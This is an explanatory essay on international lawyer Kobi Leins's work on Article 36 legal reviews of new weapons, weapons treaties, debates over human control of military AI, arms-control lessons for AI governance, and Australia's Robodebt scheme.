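# Kobi Leins on international law, new weapons and the governance of AI

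## Kobi Leins's career and the law she works with

Kobi Leins is an Australian international lawyer who has worked on disarmament, digital ethics and technical standards for artificial intelligence. She argues that existing international law already limits most new weapons, as long as states review them properly. She considers it a weak safeguard to have a human "on the loop", who watches an automated system and may step in. She also holds that the first question about any AI system is whether to use it at all.

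### From treaty work to AI standards

Leins began her career in commercial law and left it in 2004, according to *Kobi Leins*, a STEM Women profile from about 2020. She went to Geneva as a legal officer at the United Nations Compensation Commission, where she analysed and presented claims for the environmental damage that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. A year later she was explaining the treaties against biological and chemical weapons to governments and scientists. She also drew up a matrix that states could use to check their laws against the chemical weapons treaty, and many states adopted it. In 2006 she campaigned in New York for the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples for the International Service for Human Rights, and then joined the UN Secretariat. She has also managed programmes for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

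Leins told an interviewer in Carnegie Council's *New War Technologies & International Law* (2022) that her doctorate grew out of annoyance with conferences where speakers repeatedly squeezed quantum, cyber and nano into one small session at the end, and people kept insisting that no law applied. She replied with her Melbourne Law School thesis, dated 1 May 2020. *International Law Applicable to the Use of Nanomaterials in War* (Leins, 2020) examines three military uses of materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, applying to each the legal review that a state ought to carry out. It concludes that existing law is adequate in most instances, with environmental law as the exception. Australia's Defence Science Institute helped to fund the early research and supplied technical experts.

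By the time she submitted the thesis, Leins was a senior research fellow in digital ethics in the University of Melbourne's engineering and computing faculty. Carnegie Council's *Kobi Leins* describes one project there, a public map of the Australian laws that bear on cyber security. Later phases were to look for gaps in those laws and give other countries a matrix for mapping their own. The method is much the same as that of the chemical weapons matrix. In a 2023 interview, the United States Studies Centre's *Nanomaterials, international standards, AI and data ethics with Dr Kobi Leins*, she called most of her research "incredibly mundane", a matter of "mapping what exists first".

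Cambridge University Press published her book on the same subject as the thesis, *New War Technologies and International Law*, in 2022. Leins has also worked in data ethics at the bank NAB, and her entry in The Org, a business directory, lists a post as head of AI ethics and governance at Bupa, a health company.

Of her other affiliations, the one most likely to be current is with Standards Australia, the national standards body. Ageing Australia's *Dr Kobi Leins*, a speaker's profile for a talk on 6 May 2026, describes her as one of Standards Australia's experts on the AI work of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). She is probably still an honorary or visiting senior fellow (the title varies) at King's College London, where The Conversation places her in the Department of War Studies. The Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York, still gave the King's affiliation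 on a page it updated in or after June 2024, though the 2026 profile leaves it out.

In 2023, the United States Studies Centre described Leins as a former non-resident fellow of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. She also sat on the advisory board of the Carnegie Council's Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative, and the Council now lists her as a former member. At the IEEE, a professional association for engineers, she co-founded a group on responsible innovation in AI and the life sciences.

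### What Article 36 requires

The review that Leins modelled in the thesis comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that adds a new weapon to its forces to determine whether the weapon's use "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that binds that state. Two countries can therefore review the same weapon honestly and reach different answers if they have joined different treaties.

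Article 36 requires governments to review new "means or methods of warfare", which include weapons and equipment as well as the ways forces use them. The duty applies to the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of a weapon, so a government that buys from a foreign manufacturer must carry out a review, as must the inventor's government. Leins reads "new" as including modified versions of existing weapons. The duty does not cover general scientific research, but it is hard to apply to work that falls between general research and a finished weapon, especially university research funded by a military. Leins treats the right moment to review such work as an open question. Selling or transferring a weapon does not by itself trigger the duty, though according to a 1987 commentary on the Protocol, a review is prudent for weapons under international scrutiny.

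A review can find that the law forbids a weapon outright, forbids only some uses of it, or forbids none. If only some uses are forbidden, the state may still adopt the weapon, but its forces must keep to the lawful uses. Each state conducts its own reviews, usually through military lawyers, civilian lawyers or a committee.

Because so much depends on use, Article 82 of the Protocol also obliges states to have legal advisers available to military commanders during a conflict. These advisers deal with the use a commander is contemplating, while the reviewer works from the use the designers expect.

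Formally, Article 36 binds only the parties to the Protocol. Sweden and the United States both set up formal reviews in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed, and the United States has never ratified it. Leins argues that the requirement applies to every state, because all states must make sure that their weapons comply with the law and a review is the only effective way to do it. Natalia Jevglevskaja, a legal scholar whom Leins cites, argued in 2018 that too few states carry out reviews, or regard them as a legal obligation, for a general rule to exist. Leins answers that the point is moot because states need the reviews anyway. That seems right as practical advice, but it leaves a legal gap. A duty not to use unlawful weapons is not quite the same as a duty to review weapons formally beforehand, and a state outside the Protocol could accept the first duty and deny the second.

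### Treaties and custom

Jevglevskaja's objection rests on the difference between treaty law and customary international law. A treaty binds the states that join it, and they must carry it out in good faith. Custom binds states without any signature, but only if states generally behave in a certain way and do so because they accept it as law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) has required that practice to be "both extensive and virtually uniform".

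Customary law matters most where no treaty applies. Several older weapons treaties, for example, covered only wars between states. But in 1995 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found a general consensus that the ban on chemical weapons also applies in internal conflicts, and Colombia's Constitutional Court reached the same result that year.

Some customary rules cover every weapon, including those that no treaty names. Forces may not use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. Nor may they cause combatants unnecessary suffering, which the ICJ defined in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons as "a harm greater than that unavoidable to achieve legitimate military objectives". The court did not accept Russia and France's argument that the rule on suffering could outlaw a weapon only if states had banned it by treaty. The court's position is important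 to Leins's work because inventors will always be ahead of treaty drafters, and a general rule applies to a weapon from the day it exists.

### The weapons treaties

Some of the wording in treaties on particular weapons comes from an attempt to get around an earlier ban. A declaration made at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating gas. At Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters and let the wind carry it. Germany later argued that this did not breach the declaration because it had used no projectiles. A commission after the First World War rejected the argument, but no individual was ever held responsible for the attack. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 closed the loophole by banning the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices", along with bacteriological warfare. It left countries free to make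 and store such weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) ended that freedom for germs and toxins. States may not develop, make, stockpile or keep biological agents in types or amounts that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", and they may not have equipment for delivering such agents in war. A laboratory can hold a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but not a tonne, which is far more than testing requires. The BWC has no inspectors to check that states comply.

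The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that members comply. Leins counted 192 parties to it in 2020, compared with 178 for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), by contrast, is a framework from 1980 to which states attach protocols, each on one kind of weapon. A state can be bound by some protocols and not others. Protocol I bans weapons whose primary effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, such as splinters of glass. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, mainly to protect civilians. Many governments had wanted a complete ban in the 1970s but did not get one. Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers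 whose specific purpose is to blind people permanently. States agreed to it before any army had used such a laser in battle.

A reviewer has to read the qualifying words in these protocols closely. Protocol III covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, so it leaves out a bomb that works by blast and burns incidentally. A laser that dazzles for a few minutes falls outside Protocol IV. The reviewer needs to know what the designers intended, which the weapon's physical effects alone may not show.

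### Updating a treaty without rewriting it

Amending a treaty means reopening negotiations among nearly two hundred governments, so states usually choose the easier option of agreeing on what the existing words cover. The law of treaties helps because it requires lawyers to interpret a text in the light of its object and purpose.

The parties to the BWC meet every five years at a review conference and issue a final document. Article I of the convention bans making and keeping biological weapons but does not mention their use. In 2011 the conference reaffirmed, without changing the 1972 text, that any use for non-peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I".

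The CWC also has review conferences, and the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is its standing source of technical advice. The board reports to the organisation's director-general, who passes its findings to the member states with a response. Every five years, the board prepares a large survey of new science for the review conference. In its 2018 survey, it concluded that nanoparticles carrying a chemical agent would count as a delivery system and so fall under the ban. Leins said in 2023 that states regularly update the convention's annex of listed chemicals, but her own thesis cites a 2009 complaint by the scholar Margaret Kosal that nobody had updated the lists since 1997.

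None of this advice is binding. Leins argues that it is still worth relying on because states usually accept the board's reports without controversy, and because a government that later claimed an exception for some new material would have trouble showing good faith. Her argument is persuasive as long as governments agree with one another. A state that wants an exception badly enough can still argue over the wording, as Germany did after Ypres.

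### Reviewing a new bullet

If an army wants to adopt a rifle bullet with a new kind of core, the reviewer first needs to know what it does to a body. Leins told the United States Studies Centre that in the traditional test, technicians in Switzerland fire the round into a block of fat, trace where it stops and work out what harm it would do to a person.

The reviewer then checks the bullet against specific bans. If it explodes, the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 prohibits it, because the declaration outlaws explosive projectiles under 400 grams. If the core shatters into plastic splinters, the reviewer asks whether X-rays can detect them and whether splintering is the main way the bullet wounds. If the bullet has a toxic coating, the reviewer would consider the Chemical Weapons Convention and much older rules against poison.

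A bullet that passes all of these must still satisfy the general rules. A soldier must be able to aim it reliably at a military target, and it must not wound more severely than necessary to put an enemy out of action. The second rule has no numerical threshold. In the 1990s Robin Coupland, a former war surgeon, led an ICRC project that tried to supply one by sorting weapons according to medical data on the injuries they cause. Some states objected to defining the rule that way, and reviewers still have to use their judgement, comparing the new round with weapons that states have already condemned, such as explosive bullets and barbed spears.

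Last, the reviewer considers where troops will fire the weapon. A round that goes through several walls may be acceptable in open country but far too dangerous to the neighbours in a block of flats. In that case the review should approve the round with limits, and the Article 82 adviser has to make sure commanders know them.

All of this depends on someone being able to measure the injury. The physics of a bullet is familiar, and the wound can be examined. The engineered materials that Leins studied are much harder to examine. "How do you evaluate something you can't see?" she asked in the Carnegie Council interview. Some of the materials she meant may also stay in the body permanently.

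## Legal review and human control of weapons that use AI

### Who reviews a weapon, and when

An army rarely decides on a particular day that a line of research has become a weapon. By the time anyone calls the project a weapon, it may already have a budget, a contractor and officers who want it. Leins therefore asks the people who set a project's first specifications to check whether anybody will be able to review the result. She leaves the exact timing of the review open. The legal scholar Russell Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the duty to review starts as soon as a state pays a company or a university to research a new weapon, though an early review can be light. Surveillance software for the police comes under the duty once the state sees a use for it in war.

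The reviewer must also be competent to judge the weapon. Leins points out that civilian scientists have most of the knowledge about the toxicity of newer materials. In 2017 she discussed the problem with Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, who raised the need for experts who know a technology well but don't belong to the group proposing it. Such people are increasingly hard to find, because specialists in a small field tend to be one another's colleagues.

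For AI the problem is probably worse. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja note in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that the manufacturer may hold the performance data a reviewer needs, and that contracts and trade secrets can make it harder to share. Yet a state that buys a weapon must decide for itself whether the weapon is lawful, without relying on the seller's word or another state's review, and its evidence often comes from the seller. Because governments usually keep their reviews secret, outsiders can't tell how rigorously the reviewer questioned that evidence.

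Leins sees the same shortage of expertise on the battlefield. She argues that without scientists on hand, armies in effect ask their Article 82 advisers to be lawyers, engineers, physicists, biologists and chemists at once, which is impossible. She wants independent specialists to advise the lawyers during the conflict itself, and calls this necessary but not sufficient. Buchan accepts that a commander and an Article 82 adviser may sometimes carry out a review themselves, but doubts that they will have the technical knowledge to review a weapon that uses AI. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano are less worried in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), which describes how Germany combines legal reviews of cyber tools with the planning of operations and suggests this as a model for AI. If armies adopt it, they will rely more on the advisers Leins thinks are short of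 scientific help.

### Whether the duty is custom

Leins states that the duty to review weapons is customary law, then shortly afterwards that the question is moot. She supports the first claim by arguing that states need reviews, but customary law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires.

Natalia Jevglevskaja, who thinks there is too little practice, has the better case on that test. More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 figure of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons. Courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which already contained a review duty, also supports the case for custom. The conduct of states outside the treaty then carries particular weight, and Buchan finds only two that conduct reviews, Israel and the United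 States. The United States does so as a matter of policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel praises reviews but does not call them an obligation.

Whether the point is moot depends on what a state outside the Protocol would have to do anyway. Buchan starts from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which is also customary law and obliges every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for the laws of war. A state can hardly do that if it fields weapons without checking them, so Buchan infers a duty to review them. This is close to Leins's own reasoning and gives it a better legal basis. But the duty is narrower than the one in Article 36. It applies just before a weapon enters service, not during research, and it covers only the laws of war, not human rights or environmental law. Early review and attention to the environment are two of Leins's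 main concerns.

Software creates a further gap in legal review. The United States reviews weapons and weapon systems but recognises no legal duty to review other means and methods of warfare. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Major Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, describes three tools that the US military tested in 2020. TITAN compiles targeting data from many sources, Prometheus recognises threats in the data and generates coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets to weapons. DiNapoli reports that none of them counts as a weapon system. If Article 36 were customary law, the United States would find it much harder to exclude them from review.

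Leins's reply therefore works for a government that already wants to comply, but not for one looking for the least it can do. She could fairly add that most parties to the Protocol apparently don't carry out reviews even though they have a binding duty to, which suggests that settling the legal status would not by itself produce many reviews.

### Reviewing software that learns

In her thesis on nanomaterials, Leins mentioned AI as one of several converging technologies and said that the research was relevant to any emerging technology. She did not model a review of an AI weapon, so applying her method to one is an inference. The inference is fair for the timing, expertise and independence of a review, but weaker for the weapon itself, because AI can learn, unlike nanoparticles.

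Other lawyers have since done this work. Buchan argues that a reviewer must examine any equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, even if it never fires anything. This includes Lavender and Gospel, which Israel used in Gaza, but not a navigation program. According to press reports, Lavender combines data to mark people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, while Gospel picks out buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decisions, but Buchan argues that the software must still be reviewed.

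Such a system is harder to review than a bullet for several reasons. In tests it may usually tell soldiers from civilians without anyone being able to explain how, so its record could be luck. Engineers may have trained it on biased or incomplete data. An enemy may also try to fool it, for instance by changing how a school bus looks so that the system mistakes it for a military transport. Buchan says the technical experts must show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer should restrict it to defensive use or stable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it. In one of Buchan's examples, an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun identifies people accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less accurately otherwise. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders those conditions as a checklist.

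A system that keeps learning after it passes a legal review may come to differ from the system that was reviewed. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a network so that it pursues attackers into their own networks. Vestner and Borgesano borrow a similar distinction from cyber law, between "significant" and "minor" changes, but they expect that some systems will need repeated reviews, even during hostilities. Australia's defence department intends to review autonomous weapons throughout their service.

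The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a rule that requires review only after a material change still needs constant monitoring. Buchan's examples are changes that an engineer makes on purpose, but a learning system can drift without anyone intending it, and somebody has to keep testing it to find out whether the drift is material.

Zena Assaad and Jessica Dorsey raise a harder problem for Leins in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), a paper for Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed an Article 36 review, and that the failure lay in how the army used the tools. According to press reports that DiNapoli cites, Israel's forces often ran out of good targets in earlier wars. With AI they could assemble new ones faster than they could strike them. Assaad and Dorsey think this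 speed and volume encouraged the army to rely on unverified output and contributed to unlawful harm.

If they are right, a proper review is not enough to ensure that a lawful tool is used lawfully. Leins could answer that Article 36 also covers methods of warfare, so a reviewer who knew the intended pace should have examined it, and that Article 82 exists for whatever the reviewer could not foresee. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but it depends on the army telling the reviewer how it means to use the tool, and on the use staying the same. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, an American program whose operators first used it to analyse video and later for targeting. They call this change "intention creep" and think it should prompt a new review.

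### The "Seven Myths" essay

Leins turned to AI directly in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), a short polemic she wrote with Anja Kaspersen, a senior fellow there. The essay attacks the reassurance that a person will be watching an automated system. It covers automated systems in general and does not mention Article 36.

Leins and Kaspersen begin with Stanislav Petrov, who served in the Soviet air defence forces in 1983. His job was to alert the leadership if the data supported a nuclear launch. When false alarms signalled an imminent attack, he understood the machine's limits well enough to judge correctly that it had malfunctioned. Petrov was a human in the loop and had 30 minutes to decide. Leins and Kaspersen write that automated systems now decide in milliseconds, and that policymakers have adopted the terms "on the loop", or even "nearby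 the loop", to put more distance between people and machines.

Three of their seven reasons concern how well people can understand the system. The "loop" is the whole system, including its sensors, moving parts, software and often poor historical data, and no one person can understand all of it. Few people can read the code while it is running, and fewer still have the security clearance to do so. The skills needed to question the whole system fade as automation spreads, so a future supervisor may know less than Petrov did.

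People who supervise a machine that mostly runs itself get bored and come to assume that it cannot fail. Leins and Kaspersen think these largely autonomous systems are often the most dangerous to supervise.

Many systems work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to challenge a decision before it takes effect. Network delays leave a distant supervisor even less time, and the screen doesn't show everything a person on the spot would notice.

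The remaining reason is that the "human" in the phrase usually belongs to a narrow group with its own outlook, and may neither resemble nor understand the people whom the system affects. Employers with commercial interests may also not listen to that person. Petrov could override the machine, and Leins and Kaspersen ask whether anyone in his position could do so today.

Leins and Kaspersen would first ask whether automation is the right choice for the problem at all, and whether it is suitable, lawful and ethical, rather than rely on a supervisor. If the answer is yes, they want experts from varied fields to take part throughout the system's development and use. An Article 36 review covers only part of this because, as Buchan stresses, it is a legal review with no duty to weigh ethics, policy or cost. But Goussac and Liivoja found that states generally treat the lawyers' opinion as one input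 among several, so a ministry can still turn down a weapon that its lawyers have approved. The ministry should ask Leins and Kaspersen's question when it makes that decision or, better, before the legal review starts.

### What is known about supervisors

Leins and Kaspersen cite no studies. On boredom they refer to "research data" without saying whose.

In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also thinks that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. Kahn's main concern is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even against contrary evidence. But Kahn draws a different lesson, favoring better training, testing and design, with no presumption against automating. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off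 the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. In the flight manual's words, they are to "remain out of the loop" while watching closely. Human supervision makes sense here, but human intervention would cause crashes.

DiNapoli discusses the destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died, 48 were injured, and the damage exceeded $100 million. The Navy blamed the crew for complacency, overconfidence and too little knowledge of their own systems, and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The crew had unintentionally transferred steering control from one station to another, and did not work out where it was in time.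 The ship had no AI, and the crew were confused rather than too trusting, so the case is weak evidence about automation bias. It is more relevant to whether operators understand their systems, because the crew could not tell what theirs was doing. Together, the two investigations suggest that both the crew's poor understanding of the system and its design contributed.

The supervisor's exact role also seems to matter. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the "oracle machine" from the theory of computation, a program that can pause to query an outside source, in this case a person. A query counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, other than halting the program. If the program makes no real queries, the person can only let it run or stop it, like a driver who can accept or refuse the one route a navigation system offers.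 If it makes one real query at the end, the driver can choose from several routes. If it makes many along the way, the driver and the system plan the trip together.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that a person who can only stop the system, roughly the person "on the loop" in the "Seven Myths" essay, is especially prone to automation bias, fatigue and a lack of courage. They also find that involving the person more fully makes the process easier to explain, but makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine was responsible for the outcome.

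These arguments, classifications and one failed design make Leins and Kaspersen's suspicion plausible, but they cannot show how often supervisors let a machine's mistakes through or how much training helps. Measuring that requires controlled experiments in which researchers plant errors in a system and people supervise it.

### Human control as a legal standard

DiNapoli agrees with much of the complaint about loops but still defends meaningful human control. He argues that whether someone is in the loop depends on which process is meant. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car in front. The term also sets no minimum for what the person does, so someone who isn't paying attention would still count as being in the loop. He proposes that control is meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to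 understand and shape its outcomes". People can exercise this control while designing and testing, operating or supervising a system, and less involvement at one stage requires more at another.

This gives him answers to several of the seven reasons, although he was not replying to them. A soldier can use a mortar without knowing Newton's physics, as long as its designers understood how it worked. On speed, he compares the supervisor to a conductor, who can keep the orchestra together without playing every instrument. Even if nobody can explain how an AI system works internally, people may still learn how it behaves through long testing, much as Kepler described the motion of the planets decades before Newton explained it.

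Weapons differ from orchestras and planets in ways that weaken the comparisons. A concert can go on after the conductor hears a wrong note, but DiNapoli's supervisor of a drone swarm may learn of a wrong strike only after it has killed someone, and can then correct only the next one. The planets Kepler studied do not change their behaviour, whereas an enemy may do so, or may disguise an object such as a school bus to mislead a weapon.

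The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against lethal autonomous weapons, defends a stricter rule. In *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, published on the institute's website, Jones (2020) argued for requiring people to stay in the loop of decisions to attack human targets. The requirement would not apply to missile defence, because its targets are not people. Jones assumed that a human in the loop of today's drones is a real check, an assumption that Leins and Kaspersen attacked a year later.

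DiNapoli and Jones both defend human control, but they would disagree about the US Army's C-RAM system, which shoots down incoming rockets and can run without an operator's decision. DiNapoli thinks it may still be under meaningful human control, because engineers put their judgement into its code and tested it. By the same reasoning, a thoroughly tested weapon that hunted people might also qualify, though it could not under Jones's mandate.

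The "Seven Myths" essay is therefore a stronger objection to some versions of the standard than to others. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. That standard would rule out a weapon that decides in milliseconds, as Leins and Kaspersen would presumably want. Their points about time and attention are reasons to apply it strictly. The same points are a stronger objection to a looser version that counts distant supervision as control, though DiNapoli's emphasis on design and testing is similar to their own call for experts throughout a system's life.

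Taken literally, the essay's point about understanding would also rule out human control of a warship, since no single person understands all of one. The point about representation holds however control is defined, because a small and unrepresentative group can have complete control of a weapon. On balance, the essay's arguments succeed against the loose use of the phrase but not against a strict legal standard.

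### What the drafters in Geneva have to settle

On 21 November 2026 the parties to the CCW agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, as ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not decide whether it would be binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

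The drafters will have to say whether a person must be able to stop an attack in progress. Three of the four best-known definitions of meaningful human control require some ability to intervene. DiNapoli rejects this requirement because it does not match what states do. At least 30 states already have defensive systems with some autonomy. An exception like Jones's for weapons aimed only at objects would cover many of these systems.

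They also have to decide whether the rules cover software that recommends targets. Gospel and Lavender leave the final decision to an officer, so an agreement limited to weapons that select and attack targets on their own would not cover them, even if the officer spent little time on each target.

A treaty on these weapons needs a separate clause requiring legal reviews. Every state that joined would then have to carry them out, whether or not customary law already requires them, and even if the state had stayed out of Additional Protocol I. The clause would have to specify how much a learning system may change before it must be reviewed again. The wording on human control may be the hardest to agree on. The United States has repeatedly rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" in these talks, and its own policy, as Kahn describes it, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

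## Lessons from arms control for AI, and AI governance in organisations

### A program that predicted prison sentences

Researchers decide whether to build an AI system before any ministry or company decides whether to use it. In 2019 Huajie Chen and colleagues presented a neural network at EMNLP, a conference on the computer processing of human language. The network predicted the charges against a defendant, the prison term for each charge and, from those, the total sentence. They trained it on published records of China's Supreme People's Court and suggested that judges could use it to check their colleagues' rulings.

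The study caused some debate. In *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), Leins and two computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, Lau and Baldwin, asked whether the conference should have published the study, who should have made that decision, and on what basis.

They used data statements as their main basis. These are structured accounts of where a dataset came from, why it was made and whom it might harm. Chen's team had removed the defendants' first names but left in surnames and places, which could be enough to identify someone from an ethnic minority or a thinly populated area. The team mentioned no ethical review and no contact with the defendants or the courts. Another standard question is whether anyone will update the dataset. This matters a good deal here because, if a court later annuls a conviction, a dataset that isn't updated will still imply that an innocent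 person is guilty.

The court records were already public. Other researchers had used similar ones, but Leins and colleagues argue that this doesn't excuse anyone from these checks.

A data statement can reveal careless collection, but it can't show how people should use the finished model. Even with perfect data, somebody would have to decide how much weight a judge should give to the program's answer. Leins and colleagues say that decisions about a person's freedom arguably should not involve an algorithm at all. They also discuss OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write propaganda. It then released larger versions over nine months, looked for misuse and found little. A data statement would hardly have helped, because the concern was what the model could write.

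Leins and colleagues do not say outright whether EMNLP should have rejected the sentencing study. The conference's call for papers gave reviewers no ethical grounds to reject it, though the 2020 call added some. Leins and colleagues doubt that the association behind the conference has the resources to act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it should try. They favour data statements for new datasets and raise the idea of a risk assessment for each release of code or a model, but leave open who should decide what is ethically acceptable.

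In the life sciences, governments have sometimes decided whether research can be published. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier found a way to make H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets, which made it potentially very dangerous to people. When he submitted the results to an American journal, the Dutch government required an export licence, which it later granted. The government already had the legal power to intervene, but used it only after the experiment was over. Leins and colleagues note that no export controls cover algorithms, and that algorithms are unlikely to be fatal. The second point now looks dated because of targeting software such as Lavender. They ask only that computer scientists learn to assess the ethics of their own work, as nuclear, chemical and biological scientists did before them.

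### What disarmament can teach

Leins went further in her 2022 Carnegie Council interview. She spoke mostly about nanomaterials but brought up AI several times, so applying all of her advice to AI is partly an inference.

Leins would start from existing law, because new treaties take years, and then put far more effort into compliance. A government that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention needs import and export controls, policing and rules for scientific work, and many smaller states lack the capacity to enforce them. She would also track who finances the trade in dangerous materials.

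Law is only one part of what Leins calls a "web of prevention". The web also includes teaching scientists to ask how others could misuse their work, protecting whistleblowers, and holding regular meetings between researchers and policymakers, as the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons have done since 1957. She stresses that none of these measures is enough alone, and admits that similar conversations among biologists achieved less than they could have.

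The history of arms control supports her emphasis on compliance. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by how compliance is checked. Under the strictest treaties, an independent body verifies what states do. Under others, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the treaties, has no oversight of any kind.

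Researchers often look to nuclear weapons for precedents for AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. The CWC, which Leins often uses as an example, is arguably a better comparison because civilian companies make both chemicals and AI. But it dates from an unusually favourable period. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues think that such agreements require rivals to trust each other at a time when both feel vulnerable, and that this time has passed. They see a closer parallel in the BWC. Both biological agents and autonomous weapons can be made using civilian equipment, and the major powers that blocked inspections under the BWC in 2001 now resist binding rules on autonomous weapons.

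Wan and colleagues still want a new treaty. Their model is the process that began in Oslo in 2007, in which states frustrated with the CCW negotiated a ban on cluster munitions outside it. They agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons. The ban also has no independent verification. Wan and colleagues say it has damaged the reputation of states that use cluster munitions, but they offer no measure of this. Leins's caution about new treaties therefore looks justified for the largest military powers. For smaller states that want binding rules, the Oslo process was much quicker than the CWC, which took almost a decade to negotiate.

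AI is also harder to define in a treaty than a cluster bomb. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, point out that treaties suit capabilities that states can define, limit and monitor, whereas AI may matter most through the systems it changes. Wan and colleagues describe a case that shows the difficulty. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead. According to a Military Times investigation, the likely cause was that the Pentagon's Maven system had processed old data that still listed the school as a military compound. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the investigation is right, counting missiles would not have revealed the problem.

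Shaw and colleagues want governments and AI companies to agree on restraint before armies come to depend on a system. In April 2026 their research centre brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar conference site in California, where biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The organisers later published seven non-binding principles, one of which is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. Like Leins, Shaw and colleagues take Pugwash as a model, and they warn that a process run mainly by powerful Western states and rich companies would lack legitimacy. Leins made a similar point in the interview when she said that people talk too little about power, meaning who funds a technology and for what purpose.

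Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI altogether. They argue that the United States and China are investing so much in AI because of the power it can give a state. The same rivalry would make each side suspect the other of cheating on any treaty that nobody could verify. This is less of a problem for Leins's approach than for a new ban, because an army can review its own systems without waiting for its rivals.

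### Tasks that computers should not do

Leins asked the more basic question in a chapter from about 2019, *AI for better or for worse, or AI at all?*, written for an Australian initiative for young people. It opens with a childhood song about a ball of string that can mend many things but not a broken heart. In the version Circus Bazaar later republished, Leins objects to dividing people in the debate into those who think technology will save the world and those who think it will destroy it. She wants people to be able to oppose a particular use of AI without being dismissed as enemies of technology.

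Her main example is Robodebt, an Australian programme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The welfare department took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The calculation would show $500 in every fortnight, including those with no pay, and the person would seem to have claimed too much. The department automatically sent letters demanding an explanation, and debt notices soon followed. Leins points out that a creditor is legally expected to prove a debt, but that Robodebt in practice left people to disprove it. A senator who chaired hearings on the scheme reported that every hearing included accounts of suicidal thoughts or a severe decline in mental health after a letter.

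Robodebt's calculation was simple division, and a clerk could have made the same error by hand. It counts as AI only because Leins defines the term to include ordinary algorithms. The case is better evidence against removing people from decisions and ignoring the burden of proof than against AI itself.

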